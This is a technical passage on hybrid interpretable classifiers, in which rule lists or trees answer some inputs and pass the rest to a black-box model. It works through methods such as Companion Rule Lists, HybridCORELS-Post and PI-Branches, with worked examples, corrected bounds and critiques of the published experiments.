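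$$\text{change in } J \le \frac{s}{N} + \frac{\beta s}{N} - \lambda.$$

If the right-hand side is negative, removing the rule improves the model. A rule in the best set must therefore satisfy

$$s \ge \frac{N\lambda}{1 + \beta}.$$

In the example, the corrected minimum is 10/1.5, or about 6.7, so the rule with a support of eight meets it. A stricter bound would not hold in general. If h made only seven errors and the rule corrected them all, J would be 0.065 with the rule and 0.07 without it.

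The corrected bound also applies to negative rules. For these, Wang and Lin do account for the lost transparency, but they get 1 − β where the calculation gives 1 + β. Penalizing conditions instead of rules doesn't fix either of their bounds, since the rule in the example could have a single condition.

For positive rules, the error makes little difference in practice. With N = 1,000, λ = 0.005 and β = 0.5, the published minimum is five examples and the corrected one is four, but few people would rely on a rule supported by only four examples.

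The error for negative rules can be serious. If β = 0.9 and the other values stay the same, the published minimum is 50 examples and the corrected one is three. A negative rule that took over 49 inputs from h without changing the number of errors would lower J by 0.039, but FP-Growth would discard it. As β approaches 1, the published minimum grows without limit, and Wang's experiments used values of β from 0 to 1. The loss is therefore greatest for users who value transparency most. Setting the minimum to Nλ/(1 + β) for both positive and negative rules fixes the problem but leaves a larger pool to search.

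### Companion Rule Lists

HyRS returns one wrapped model per run, so a user who wants a different balance between accuracy and transparency has to change β and run it again. Pan and colleagues designed Companion Rule Lists (CRL) to produce several wrapped models in one run. CRL learns one ordered list of M rules, and the black box can take over after any of them. Transparency is low if the black box takes over after the first rule and highest if the whole list is used.

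Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a list for judging credit customers. The first rule covers 40% of cases and lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The first two rules cover 70% and lower it by 0.3 points, and the whole list covers every case and lowers it by 2.8 points. Most people would probably stop after two rules. A user can also decide for each new case whether to use the rule's prediction or the black box's, so the choice doesn't have to be permanent.

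Since nobody knows in advance where users will stop, CRL tries to make all the stopping points good together. Write Tₘ and Aₘ for the transparency and accuracy of the wrapped model that uses the first m rules. With no rules, T₀ = 0 and A₀ is the accuracy of h. Plotting these points and joining them with straight lines gives the accuracy-transparency curve, and the area under it is a sum of trapezoids:

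$$\text{area} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} (T_m - T_{m-1}) \cdot \frac{A_{m-1} + A_m}{2}.$$

A user could reach the points on the straight lines by randomizing. In the credit example, a user who wanted T = 0.5 could apply the second rule to a random third of the people it matches and send the others to h. On average, the accuracy would then be a third of the way from A₁ to A₂.

CRL searches for the list that maximizes the area minus λM. The three rules from the earlier example show how the area depends on their order. Suppose again that h makes 100 errors on the 1,000 examples, and that the list has rule C first, then A, then B.

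| Rules in use | T | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0.900 |
| C | 0.02 | 89 | 0.911 |
| C, A | 0.42 | 87 | 0.913 |
| C, A, B | 0.52 | 95 | 0.905 |

The area is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1.811 \times 0.02 + 1.824 \times 0.40 + 1.818 \times 0.10) \approx 0.474.$$

With A before C, the area would be only 0.469. Pan and colleagues describe their lists as having rules of decreasing accuracy, but here the less accurate rule should come first. When rules don't overlap, the area is largest if they are ordered from lowest to highest by the net errors each adds per input it covers. This value is −0.55 for C, −0.005 for A and 0.08 for B. The order depends on how each rule compares with h, so training a list without h's predictions can easily produce the wrong order.

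The area also strongly rewards transparency. The sum stops at the transparency of the whole list, so everything beyond that point counts as zero. Adding rule B at the end raises the area by about 0.09, although B adds eight errors. Any rule that covers new inputs at the end of the list raises the area, however inaccurate it is, and only the penalty λ limits the length. A user who won't go beyond T = 0.3 may therefore get a list that CRL has shaped largely for users who want more transparency.

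Another drawback of using a single list is that each wrapped model must contain all the rules of the one before it. Rules P and Q in the earlier example cover separate groups of 300 and 200 inputs. P alone is a good choice for someone who needs T = 0.3, and Q alone for someone who needs only T = 0.2. No list made from these two rules can provide both of these models, since whichever rule comes first is part of every later model.

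The search starts with three rules from the pool and makes one of four random moves at each step:

- **Add:** insert a random rule from the pool at a random position in the list.
- **Remove:** delete a random rule from the list.
- **Switch:** swap the positions of two rules in the list.
- **Replace:** exchange a rule in the list for one from the pool.

The moves in CRL are less targeted than those in HyRS, which searches for particular errors to repair. CRL uses h's predictions only to calculate the area. It always accepts a change that improves the objective, and accepts one that lowers it with a probability that shrinks as the temperature falls. The temperature at step k is C₀/log₂(1 + k). Pan and colleagues set C₀ to 0.001 and ran 50,000 steps. With these settings, a change that lowers the objective by 0.001 has a 37% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a one in six million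 chance at the last.

### Different seeds, different models

Both methods make random choices determined by a starting number called a seed. Ferry and colleagues ran each method repeatedly with different seeds and compared the transparency of the results. For HyRS, they used two datasets and 20 values of β, with the largest about 10,000 times the smallest. Runs with the same β often ended with very different transparencies, so raising β did not reliably raise T. The runs on the Adult Income census data also produced the jump mentioned earlier, from 0 to 0.5 at around β = 0.01.

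The jump and the variation between seeds need not have the same cause. A perfect search would always reach the lowest possible J, which would remove most of the variation, but it could still produce a jump. Suppose one rule claims half of the inputs without changing the number of errors, and λ = 0.005. Adding the rule lowers J only when β is above 0.005/0.5 = 0.01. If the pool has no other useful rule, T is 0 below that value and 0.5 above it, and no choice of β gives 0.25. When β is close to 0.01, the models with and without the rule have nearly the same J, so it is hard to tell from J whether a run has ended with the wrong one.

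CRL was supposed to make transparency easier to control, but it also often missed the target. Ferry and colleagues ran it with ten seeds on the Adult Income data and on COMPAS data about reoffending. In half of the COMPAS runs, a user who wanted T to be at least 0.5 would have had to accept about 0.75. In half of the Adult Income runs, a user who wanted at least 0.25 would have had to accept 0.5. In both cases, the rules would answer about a quarter of all inputs that the user would have left to the black box, possibly with a loss of accuracy.

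Applying the last rule to a random share of the people it matches would meet the target on average, but the rule would no longer be a sufficient explanation.

A more practical remedy is to run the search with many seeds and settings and choose among the results using held-out examples. This takes a reasonable amount of computing time. Ferry and colleagues tried about 100 settings for each method in their comparisons and allowed up to an hour per run. If 100 runs produce no model with the desired transparency, the user still can't tell whether the pool contains no suitable rules or the search failed to find them.

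## Learning the rules with guarantees

When a random search fails to find good rules, an exact search can determine whether the pool contains any. It covers every possible rule list, and saves time by proving that large groups of lists cannot contain the best one. Ferry and colleagues built HybridCORELS-Post, an exact method for rule layers, but its proof can need more time or memory than the user has. Frost and colleagues offer a fast method that guarantees only a limit on how much worse its rules can be than the best ones.

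### CORELS and the tree of partial lists

HybridCORELS-Post adapts CORELS (Certifiably Optimal RulE ListS), an algorithm that learns rule lists that work without a black box. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues introduced CORELS in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) and used it to find the three-rule list that Rudin recommends for predicting arrests. CORELS minimizes the training error rate plus a penalty of λ per rule.

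The possible lists form a tree. The empty list is at the top, and each step down adds one rule to the end of a list, so all the lists below a given list start with its rules in the same order. The tree is far too large to search in full. With 300 candidate rules, there are 89,700 lists of two rules and about 2.3 trillion lists of five.

CORELS skips most of the tree by a method called branch and bound. In a rule list the first match decides, so a rule added at the end can't change any answer that the earlier rules give. Their mistakes are permanent. The new rules affect only the inputs that are still unclaimed, and at best the longer list gets all of those right. Write |r| for the number of rules in a partial list r. Every longer list that starts with r then has an objective of at least

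$$\frac{\text{errors of } r \text{ inside } \Omega}{N} + \lambda\,(|r| + 1).$$

CORELS tracks the best objective found so far. If the bound for r is no lower than that, none of the longer lists that start with r can improve on it, so the search skips the whole branch.

CORELS tightens the bound by counting unavoidable mistakes. Suppose ten patients have identical features, but seven have heart disease and three do not. Any rule list gives all ten the same answer and makes at least three mistakes, so CORELS adds three to the bound if r has not yet claimed these patients. The same rules also claim the same inputs in any order, so CORELS extends only the most accurate order. Five rules can be ordered in 120 ways, and Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of realistic size without this step.

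When no branches remain, the best list found is provably optimal. On datasets with hundreds of rules and thousands of examples, CORELS generally found the optimal list within seconds but needed up to about ten minutes to prove it optimal.

### What HybridCORELS-Post changes

A wrapped model has h in place of a default label, so HybridCORELS-Post counts h's mistakes on the inputs that the rules leave unclaimed:

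$$J(r) = \frac{\text{errors of } r \text{ inside } \Omega + \text{errors of } h \text{ outside } \Omega}{N} + \lambda\,|r|.$$

(A sister method, HybridCORELS-Pre, learns the rules before the black box.)

The other change is a minimum transparency, set by the user, that the chosen list must reach on the training data. The search checks this only when a list is about to become the new best. A list below the minimum cannot be chosen, but the search still extends it, because longer lists cover more inputs.

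In the earlier example with rules P and Q, a minimum of 0.2 would select Q alone, which no reward could do. Ferry and colleagues keep β only as a tie-breaker, and it is so small that raising T from 0 to 1 offsets at most half an error.

The CORELS bound remains valid after these changes. The rules' mistakes inside Ω are still permanent, but a later rule may cover inputs outside Ω that the black box h gets wrong and correct those mistakes. Adding h's mistakes to the bound would therefore make it too high, and the search could rule out a list that becomes the best once rule C is added and corrects 11 errors. The minimum transparency requirement only excludes some lists, so it can't make any list better than the bound allows. Comparing different orders of the rules also remains valid, because T and h's mistakes outside Ω depend only on which inputs the rules cover.

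Ferry and colleagues keep the adjustment for identical examples unchanged, which is correct if h uses the same features as the rules. But a black box may use a patient's exact age while the rules use only an age range, and Wang's crowdfunding network used a week of activity data that was not available to the rules. Such a black box could classify all ten patients above correctly, so a bound that assumes three mistakes would be too high. A safe version of the adjustment counts, for each group of identical examples, the smaller of two numbers: the mistakes a rule cannot avoid and the mistakes h actually makes.

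Another of CORELS's shortcuts fails when transparency must meet a minimum. Angelino and colleagues prove that every rule in an optimal list covers at least λN examples that earlier rules do not, because otherwise deleting the rule would improve the list. But deleting a rule may lower transparency below the minimum. If T must be at least 0.5 and the other rules cover 498 of 1,000 inputs, a rule that covers only two more may be necessary.

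### A search by hand

The earlier rules A, B and C can show how the search works. Again, N = 1,000, λ = 0.005, the rules don't overlap, and h makes 100 errors in total. A fourth candidate, D, covers 450 other inputs. On those inputs, D makes 95 errors and h makes 40. The user wants T to be at least 0.4.

The objective is easier to work with when multiplied by 1,000, because a list's score is then its number of errors plus five per rule. The tie-breaker is too small to matter here. Ferry and colleagues start from a trivial list that gives everyone the more common label. If that list makes 440 errors, its score is 445. The search then tries the short lists first.

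| List | T | Errors of the wrapped model | Score | Lowest possible score of a longer list | What the search does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 100 | 100 | 5 | T too low; extends it |
| A | 0.40 | 98 | 103 | 38 | New best; extends it |
| B | 0.10 | 108 | 113 | 30 | T too low; extends it |
| C | 0.02 | 89 | 94 | 13 | T too low; extends it |
| D | 0.45 | 155 | 160 | 105 | Skips all longer lists |
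| A, B | 0.50 | 106 | 116 | 63 | Extends it |
| A, C | 0.42 | 87 | 97 | 46 | New best; extends it |
| B, C | 0.12 | 97 | 107 | 38 | T too low; extends it |
| A, B, C | 0.52 | 95 | 110 | 71 | Extends it |

Rule D makes 95 mistakes by itself. Any longer list that starts with D has at least two rules, so its score is at least 95 + 10 = 105. Rule A has already scored 103, so the search can skip all 15 longer lists that start with D.

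Adding D to the end of another list doesn't help either. A and D together make 123 mistakes, which gives a score of at least 133, so the search can reject this list without counting h's mistakes on the remaining inputs. The only other lists contain the same rules in a different order. Four rules can form 65 lists, including the empty one, and the search has to score only nine of them to prove that A followed by C is the best.

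Rule C alone has the lowest score, but it covers only 2% of the inputs. If the user raised the minimum to 0.5, the best list would be A, B and C, with a score of 110. D's bound of 105 would then be too low to rule out the lists that start with D, so the search would have to examine them. A stricter minimum can therefore slow the search, because the best permitted list has a worse score and the search can exclude fewer branches by comparing them with it.

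The order of the two checks matters in an implementation. The hand search scores each list before deciding whether to extend it. Ferry and colleagues' pseudo-code applies the bound for longer lists before scoring the current list. An implementation that follows it literally can discard the best list if that list improves on the best found so far by no more than λ.

### What "optimal" covers

A completed search proves that no other permitted list has a lower objective on the training data for the chosen λ, minimum transparency and black box h. Vidal and Ferry call this a certificate for the interpretable component. The certificate doesn't cover h, and the search has to run again if the vendor updates h.

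The certificate also covers only the candidate rules, so the search would miss a better rule outside that set. Ferry and colleagues used 230 candidate rules for the COMPAS data and 300 for each of their two census datasets. The certificate does not show that the rules make medical or legal sense, either.

Neither the accuracy nor the minimum transparency is guaranteed on new data, though transparency seems easier to preserve. When Ferry and colleagues tested HybridCORELS-Pre, transparency was very close on the test and training data.

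Finally, the guarantee holds only if the search finishes. Ferry and colleagues limited each run to one hour of processor time and 8 GB of memory. If a run reaches either limit, the method returns the best list so far without a guarantee. They don't report how many runs finished, so some of their lists may lack the guarantee. A small λ makes finishing harder because it rules out fewer lists. If the best objective so far is 0.30, a λ of 0.01 rules out lists of more than 30 rules, while a λ of 0.0001 allows up to 3,000, which excludes nothing when there are only 300 candidates. Ferry and colleagues tried both values.

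Jabbar Zare and colleagues allowed only five minutes per run, also with 8 GB. They added another hard constraint that limits how much the share of people covered by the rules may differ between demographic groups. The search checks this limit at the same step as the minimum transparency. The existing bounds remain valid because the constraint only reduces the set of permitted rule lists, and the order of the rules doesn't affect which people they cover. Other requirements that depend only on the region the rules cover could be added the same way.

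### A list for employment data

One of the lists that HybridCORELS-Post learned predicts whether a person has a job. The ACS Employment data describe 203,358 Texas residents in 2018 by ten social and economic features. The black box is AdaBoost, which combines the weighted votes of many very simple classifiers. The "reference person" is usually whoever owns or rents the home.

| Step | Conditions | Prediction |
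|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest age group, and female | Not employed |
| 2 | Husband or wife of the reference person, and no disability | Employed |
| 3 | Highest age group, and native-born | Not employed |
| 4 | Reference person, and no disability | Employed |
| Otherwise | None | Whatever h predicts |

These four rules answer 73.0% of the test cases, and the wrapped model is right on 73.7% of all test cases. Both figures may be slightly inflated because Ferry and colleagues chose their examples for high test accuracy.

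The order of the rules matters. A native-born husband in the highest age group with no disability matches both the second and the third rule. Because the second comes first, the model predicts that he is employed. His wife, if she is in the same age group, matches the first rule and gets the opposite prediction. A reader can see this difference between men and women immediately and ask whether it is acceptable, a question the certificate does not cover.

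Random local search did as well on the same data split. Companion Rule Lists produced five rules with the same test accuracy and a transparency of 75.8%. In this case, the practical advantages of the exact method are control over T and, if the run finished, a proof. It did not produce a more accurate model.

### Exact search for trees

Ferry and colleagues suggested extending their approach to optimal decision trees. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* does so with PI-Branches, which builds on an exact tree search that Chaouki and colleagues published in 2025. Each leaf of the tree either predicts its most common label or passes its inputs to h. For a leaf with n training examples, the cost is

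$$\frac{1}{N}\min\{\text{errors of the most common label},\; \text{errors of } h + \beta n\}.$$

Here β is the price of passing an input to h, and the full objective adds a penalty of λ per leaf.

As in CORELS, the search skips work by assuming the best possible outcome. Splitting a leaf adds at least one leaf, and so a penalty of at least λ, even if the new leaves make no mistakes. If a leaf's loss is already λ or less, splitting it can't help. With N = 1,000 and λ = 0.01, the search doesn't need to split any leaf with ten errors or fewer. The penalty for passing inputs to h is never negative, so the argument also holds for wrapped models.

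PI-Branches finished for all 20 values of β on 18 of 20 datasets. On the other two, it ran out of memory even with up to 28 GB. These were the largest datasets in the comparison, with 8,124 and 10,459 examples, but they are much smaller than the employment data. The experiments also simplified the problem by splitting each numerical feature only once, at its median. They limited trees to ten levels, which removes the method's full guarantee.

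The earlier comparison found that exact search had little benefit on 15 real datasets but helped on the three MONK problems, which are artificial puzzles. A greedy method builds a tree one question at a time, picking the one that looks best at that moment. In the MONK problems, single features predict the label poorly unless they are combined, so the greedy method has no good first question. Exact search can find the right combination. PI-Branches is therefore most useful when the dataset is small and an analyst suspects that the label depends on such combinations.

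Heile and colleagues gave up the certificate to handle larger problems. They use a fast, nearly optimal tree search and connect several trees in sequence. Each tree passes its difficult cases to the next, and the last tree passes the remainder to h. This can improve even on an optimal single tree. Suppose the optimal tree passes two separate groups to h, and the same additional split would let it predict half of each group itself. The single tree would need that split in two places, and the penalty for two extra splits may outweigh the gain. A second tree that receives both groups together needs that split only once. The sequence can still be written as one rule list, with one rule for each leaf that makes a prediction.

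### A greedy method with a limit on the loss

Frost and colleagues build a rule list one rule at a time, without revisiting earlier choices. The user sets a target transparency and the minimum number of examples each rule must cover. At each step, the algorithm looks at the examples that no earlier rule covers. Among the rules that cover enough of these examples, it picks the one with the lowest error rate on those it covers. It then removes the covered examples and repeats until the list reaches the target. With 300 candidate rules, building a list of 15 takes at most 4,500 rule evaluations, whereas an exact search may have to consider trillions of lists.

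The guarantee compares the result with any list that the user might wish to have found. Suppose there is a list with k rules and transparency T*, which is wrong on a share b of the inputs it claims. Frost and colleagues call the two adjustable numbers in their theorem α and β; here they are γ and δ, with 0 < γ < δ < 1. Set the minimum size of a rule to γT*/k of all examples and the target transparency to (1 − δ)T*. The algorithm then returns a list with

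- at most k/γ rules,
- a transparency of at least (1 − δ)T*,
- a share of mistakes among its claimed inputs of at most b/(δ − γ).

The proof first rewrites the k rules of the comparison list so that they don't overlap. The second rule becomes "matches rule 2 but not rule 1", and so on. Together the rules cover T*N examples and make bT*N mistakes.

While the algorithm is still running, it has claimed fewer than (1 − δ)T*N examples, so at least δT*N of the examples in the comparison list are still available. Some of the k rules may have too few examples left to meet the minimum size. Each of these has fewer than γT*N/k, so together they have at most γT*N. The rules that are still large enough cover the remaining examples, of which there are at least (δ − γ)T*N. This is more than zero, so the algorithm always has a rule to choose.

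These remaining rules make at most bT*N mistakes in total. Their combined share of mistakes is therefore at most

$$\frac{bT^*N}{(\delta - \gamma)T^*N} = \frac{b}{\delta - \gamma}.$$

At least one of them must be no worse than this average. The algorithm picks the best rule available, so its choice also meets the limit. The same holds at every step and therefore for the whole list. The minimum size limits the number of rules, because each new rule brings the list at least γT*/k closer to its target.

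With γ = 1/4 and δ = 1/2, the list has at most k/(1/4) = 4k rules, transparency of at least T*/2, and at most b/(1/2 − 1/4) = 4b mistakes per claimed input. The limit on rules can be tightened to 2k, because each rule adds at least T*/(4k) and the algorithm stops once transparency reaches T*/2. The proof by Frost and colleagues also implies this tighter limit.

For a comparison list with three rules, T* = 0.6 and mistakes on 5% of its inputs, the theorem guarantees at least T = 0.3 and mistakes on at most 20%. That is a large loss, and if the comparison list were wrong on 12.5% of its inputs, the limit would be 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Other choices of γ and δ reduce the loss in transparency or the loss in accuracy, but increase the other. To keep 90% of the transparency, δ must be 0.1, and with γ = 0.05 the limit on mistakes rises to 20b. The theorem is most useful as evidence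 that the greedy approach can't fail completely when a short and very accurate list exists.

The theorem's conditions are also demanding, because the algorithm must be able to choose the rewritten rules, each of which can combine up to k of the original ones. With 300 candidates and k = 4, there are about 331 million ways to choose four rules, before allowing for negations. Frost and colleagues' experiments used rules with at most three conditions and chose the minimum size by cross-validation, which tests each setting on data held out from training. The theorem doesn't directly cover most comparisons a user of those lists might want to make.

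The guarantee covers only the mistakes of the rules themselves, not the accuracy of the wrapped model, because the algorithm selects rules without using h. With the rules from the hand search and a target of 0.4, it would choose only rule A, and the wrapped model would make 98 errors. HybridCORELS-Post adds rule C, which reduces the total to 87.

Only the length of the list depends on h. Frost and colleagues choose the longest list for which the wrapped model's error rate on validation data is at most half a percentage point above h's. If the validation data matched the counts in the hand search, and the minimum size were low enough to admit rule C, the algorithm would rank the rules A, C, B, D. The limit would be 105 errors. The first three rules give 95 errors and adding D raises the total to 150, so the algorithm would keep A, C and B, the same rules exact search selects for a minimum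 transparency of 0.5.

Because the rules are selected without using h, their ranking stays the same if the vendor replaces the black box, and the hospital only has to recalculate where to stop.

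## Using rules to correct the black box's errors

A learning procedure can find a correction only if its data include examples that the black box h gets wrong. As Heile and colleagues warned, h can look better than it is on its training data, which may then contain almost no errors to correct.

### Why the training data contain too few errors

Suppose h makes 10 errors on its 1,000 training examples and 150 on 1,000 new ones. A candidate rule covers 100 inputs in each set. The rule is too simple to memorise individual examples, so it makes about 20 errors in each set. On the same inputs, h makes one error in the training set and 35 in the new set. With λ = 0.005, as before, we would reject the rule based on the training set but accept it based on the new set.

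| Data | Rule wrong | Black box wrong | Change in errors | Enters when β exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 20 | 1 | +19 | (5 + 19)/100 = 0.24 |
| New examples | 20 | 35 | −15 | (5 − 15)/100 = −0.10 |

A procedure that uses the training predictions would reject this rule at any β below 0.24, although the rule would remove 15 errors from every 1,000 new inputs.

With only 10 training errors to correct, even a perfect rule layer could raise training accuracy by just one percentage point. The repair step in Hybrid Rule Sets, which picks examples that the current model gets wrong, would mostly pick errors made by the rules. The 10 errors may also be atypical. When a flexible model fails to fit an example, the recorded label may be wrong, and a rule that "corrects" h there would reproduce that mistake.

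If h makes no training errors, a rule has nothing to correct, and any error it makes is a new one. The objective then ranks rules by their own accuracy, as it would without h, because h's predictions are identical to the true labels.

### Held-out and cross-fitted predictions

The simplest remedy is to learn the rules from held-out examples, meaning examples that were not used to train h. In the example above, 1,000 held-out examples would contain about 150 errors instead of 10. A hospital that bought its black box may have such data in its patient records, provided the vendor did not train on them. Otherwise, someone has to set examples aside before training h, which leaves fewer examples for training. Measuring the final accuracy requires a third set of examples, because the procedure chose rules that do well on the held-out set.

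Cross-fitting avoids giving up data. An engineer divides the 1,000 examples into five groups of 200, trains a copy of the black box on four groups, and uses it to predict the fifth. The engineer repeats this for each group, so every example gets a prediction from a copy that was not trained on it. This requires access to the training procedure, so a hospital that bought a finished score cannot do it. Each copy is also trained on 800 examples instead of the 1,000 used for h, so the copies probably make slightly more errors than h, and not all the same ones. Rules learned this way tend to correct errors that this type of model makes repeatedly and miss errors specific to h.

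Random forests can produce held-out predictions without extra training. Each tree is trained on a random sample that leaves out about 37% of the examples, so the prediction for each example can be made using only the trees that were not trained on it.

The main papers on rule layers appear to have used none of these remedies. Wang and Lin define the problem as learning from the black box's predictions on the training set. Wang describes the same input for Hybrid Rule Sets, and the instructions for Wang's published code call the black box's predictions "Ybtrain". Pan and colleagues trained all their models on the same 80% of the data in each round. Ferry and colleagues trained both the black box and the rules on the same 60% of the data, and chose the settings on a separate 20%. Choosing settings on separate data helps pick the best of the rule lists found, but it cannot recover a rule that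 the search rejected because h looked more accurate than it was.

How much this mattered depends on how closely each black box fit its training data. Ferry and colleagues found that wrapped models beat the black box alone mainly with HybridCORELS-Pre, which learns its rules first and so cannot correct the black box's errors. HybridCORELS-Post can correct those errors, yet it showed less of this improvement. A shortage of training errors would produce that result, but they did not test this explanation.

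The same doubt applies to a claim about Companion Rule Lists. Their average area under the accuracy-transparency curve on census data was 0.851, compared with 0.835 and 0.847 for two methods that learn rule lists without h. Pan and colleagues attribute the higher average to the use of h's predictions. But if their random forest fit the training data closely, its predictions added little information beyond the labels, and more of the improvement came from using an objective that rewards the whole curve.

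### Overriding an uncertain model

Another approach is to learn the rules from the labels alone and use them only when h is unsure. Wielinga and Heyninck tested this in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025). The FOLD-R++ algorithm learns general rules with exceptions. One of its heart-disease rules predicts no disease if the thal test is normal and the maximum heart rate is above 71, unless one of seven exceptions applies. Nearly every patient's maximum heart rate is above 71. One exception covers patients whose chest pain type is "asymptomatic" and who have at least one coloured vessel, and this exception has its own exception.

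In this design, the black box h first gives a prediction and a confidence score. If the score is above 0.6, its prediction is used. Otherwise, the rules make the prediction. The claimed region Ω therefore consists of the inputs on which h's score is 0.6 or lower, so a reader can't tell from the rules alone whether a patient belongs to it. Learning the rules doesn't depend on h's training errors, so a perfect fit to the training data doesn't interfere with it. However, an overfitted h may give wrong predictions high confidence scores, which would let them pass the threshold uncorrected.

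Wielinga and Heyninck combined the rules with four types of black box on five medical and biological datasets, using ten random splits into 80% training and 20% test data. The table gives the average test accuracy in percent for the support vector machine (SVM), which gained the most, and for the most accurate black box on each dataset.

| Dataset | Rules alone | SVM | SVM with rules | Best black box | Best black box with rules |
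|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 74.3 | 63.5 | 71.3 | 80.9 (neural network) | 80.2 |
| Autism screening | 93.4 | 72.6 | 94.0 | 97.5 (neural network) | 97.7 |
| Breast cancer | 94.4 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 96.4 (random forest) | 95.5 |
| E. coli proteins | 95.2 | 57.1 | 87.5 | 96.3 (random forest) | 96.5 |
| Kidney disease | 62.0 | 91.4 | 93.1 | 100.0 (random forest) | 99.9 |

Across all 20 combinations, the rules produced six statistically significant gains and two significant losses, both for random forests. The tests probably overstate the certainty because the ten splits reuse the same examples. None of the best black boxes gained significantly, and the best one for breast cancer lost 0.9 points.

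The largest gains, including the one on the autism data, are poor evidence that rules can correct a black box's errors, because the SVMs were so weak. The autism SVM's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positive cases found, was 84.1%. A classifier with the same accuracy that labels everyone positive gets exactly this score, so the SVM had apparently learned almost nothing. On the heart and E. coli data, the rules alone were more accurate than the SVM with rules, so a user with such an SVM would do better to discard it.

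On the kidney data, rules that were only 62% accurate improved an SVM that was 91% accurate. But the rules' own scores are close to those of a program that labels everyone as ill. If the rules did label everyone as ill, the gain came from predicting "ill" whenever the SVM's confidence was low, and lowering the SVM's threshold for a positive prediction might have worked as well.

The fourth black box, a nearest-neighbour classifier, had identical results with and without the rules on all five datasets, probably because it takes a vote among five neighbours by default. With two categories, the winner always gets at least three of the five votes, so the confidence never falls below 0.6. Any method that uses a confidence threshold needs a check that the threshold suits the black box.

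### Finding an error and knowing the right answer

A low confidence score signals a possible error but doesn't identify the right answer. If the only categories are "heart disease" and "no heart disease" and one is wrong, the other must be right. But with five categories, ruling one out still leaves four possible answers.

Let u be the share of flagged predictions that really are wrong, and v the share of those for which the replacement label is right. Replacing the flagged predictions corrects a share uv of them. It also spoils the share 1 − u that were right to begin with. Replacement therefore reduces errors only if uv is greater than 1 − u, which means

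$$u > \frac{1}{1 + v}.$$

With two categories, v is always 1, so it is enough for more than half of the flagged predictions to be wrong. If the replacement is right half the time, more than two-thirds must be wrong. If it is a random guess among four remaining labels, more than 80% must be wrong.

Paulo Shakarian and colleagues treat detecting errors and correcting them as separate tasks. In *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (2023), they worked with neural networks that infer how a person is travelling from a record of their movements. Detection rules flag a predicted label as probably wrong when certain conditions hold, and correction rules assign a new label. They chose detection rules to improve precision while limiting how many correct predictions are lost. They reported better accuracy, including when the trajectories changed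 after training.

Detecting errors can be useful even without correcting them, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network predicts "bus" 1,000 times and is right 850 times. A rule flags 100 of these predictions because the speed is unusually high for a bus, and 60 of the 100 are wrong. Of the 900 that remain, 810 are right, so precision rises from 85% to 90%. A person can review the 100 flagged cases. Replacing their labels automatically would help only if the new label was right for more than 40 of the 60 errors, because the 40 correct labels would be replaced too.

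### Rules written by users

Sometimes the black box is wrong because the right answer has changed. For example, a bank may have approved certain loans only for people over 30 and then lowered the limit to 26. The old records still label applicants aged 27 to 30 as rejected, so neither held-out nor cross-fitted predictions would reveal the error. In *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2022) let a user write the correction directly, without retraining the model.

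The system shows the user a prediction and a rule that approximates how the model reached it, such as "over 30, income above 50,000 and a master's degree". The user edits the rule, for example by changing 30 to 26, and the system stores both versions. It then looks for new applicants who satisfy only one version, such as a 28-year-old with the required income and degree.

Daly and colleagues offer two ways to handle this applicant. The hard version gives the user's label, "approve", like an ordinary rule layer. The soft version changes the applicant's age to 31, runs the black box again and uses the new decision, so the applicant may still be rejected, for instance because of unpaid debts. The user can therefore change one criterion without writing down all the others. But the black box still makes the decision, so the edited rule doesn't fully explain it.

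Daly and colleagues tested both versions on four public datasets. The black box was logistic regression, a simple model that weighs features. They repeated each experiment 50 times with a simulated user instead of human users. The simulated user's edits came from rules learned from the entire dataset, including the test examples. No real user could have that much information, so the results are probably too favourable.

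In the first experiment, the model retrained each time another 20% of the data arrived. The soft version improved accuracy between retrainings and usually did better than the hard version. The exception was tic-tac-toe, where simple rules define a win and the hard version did best. In another experiment, the model started with only 2% of the data and received feedback on ten examples at a time. Retraining on the new labels soon overtook the soft version, because the frozen model knew too little for a changed input to help. The hard version did better than retraining, but each correction gave it a whole rule, which contains far more information than one label.

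These experiments show that the mechanism works when the edits are good, but not how well real staff would write such rules. None of them involved an actual policy change.

### Correcting a biased decision-maker

The black box can also be a person, whom nobody can retrain and whose past decisions often lack a verified right answer. In *Augmented Fairness*, Wang and Saar-Tsechansky (2020) learn rules that decide some of the person's cases instead. They aim to reduce both the total number of errors and bias, which they measure as the difference between two groups in how often people who deserve the favourable outcome receive it.

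The method starts with past decisions but no true labels, though it can obtain a limited number, for example from a panel of experts. It first collects candidate rules with up to three conditions and a support of at least 5%. A genetic algorithm then maintains a population of rule sets and combines the better ones to produce offspring. Each rule in a parent set has a 50% chance of passing to the offspring, and random changes add new rules and drop others.

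Every two rounds, the algorithm requests more labels. It estimates each rule's prediction on ten random resamples of the data and favours examples where the estimates vary most. When the labelling budget runs out, it returns several rule sets, none of which is worse than another on both error and bias. A user can then choose how much accuracy to give up for less bias.

In one model for predicting high incomes, the rules reduced the bias between men and women from 0.18 to 0.04, but they added about one more error per 100 people than they corrected, raising the error rate from 0.16 to 0.17. One rule predicts a high income for wives with at least ten years of education, except those whose level is "some college". This increases the number of women predicted to have high incomes, and readers can see that the rule does so by using marital status and sex.

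Wang and Saar-Tsechansky also tested how many labels the method needs. Using 10% of the true labels instead of 1% clearly improved the results, but using all of them added little more. On the census data, 1% would be roughly 300 labels. At every number of labels tested, the method did better than an earlier approach that reverses some decisions at random to equalise the groups. However, choosing the final rule sets requires additional labels for a separate validation set.

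A linear model trained on the true labels stood in for the decision-maker, so no human took part in these tests either. Real people may be less consistent, and their errors may depend on things the records leave out, such as an applicant's manner in an interview. Rules based on the records could not describe such errors.

### When corrections fail

An accurate black box leaves few errors to learn from. If h is wrong on 2% of inputs, 1,000 held-out examples contain about 20 errors, and a pattern that accounts for a quarter of them would appear only five times. Luck is then a bigger problem than it was for rule C. If 300 candidate rules each disagree with h on five examples and are no better than h in general, about nine would be right all five times by chance. Collecting 150 errors, as in the first example, would take 7,500 held-out examples.

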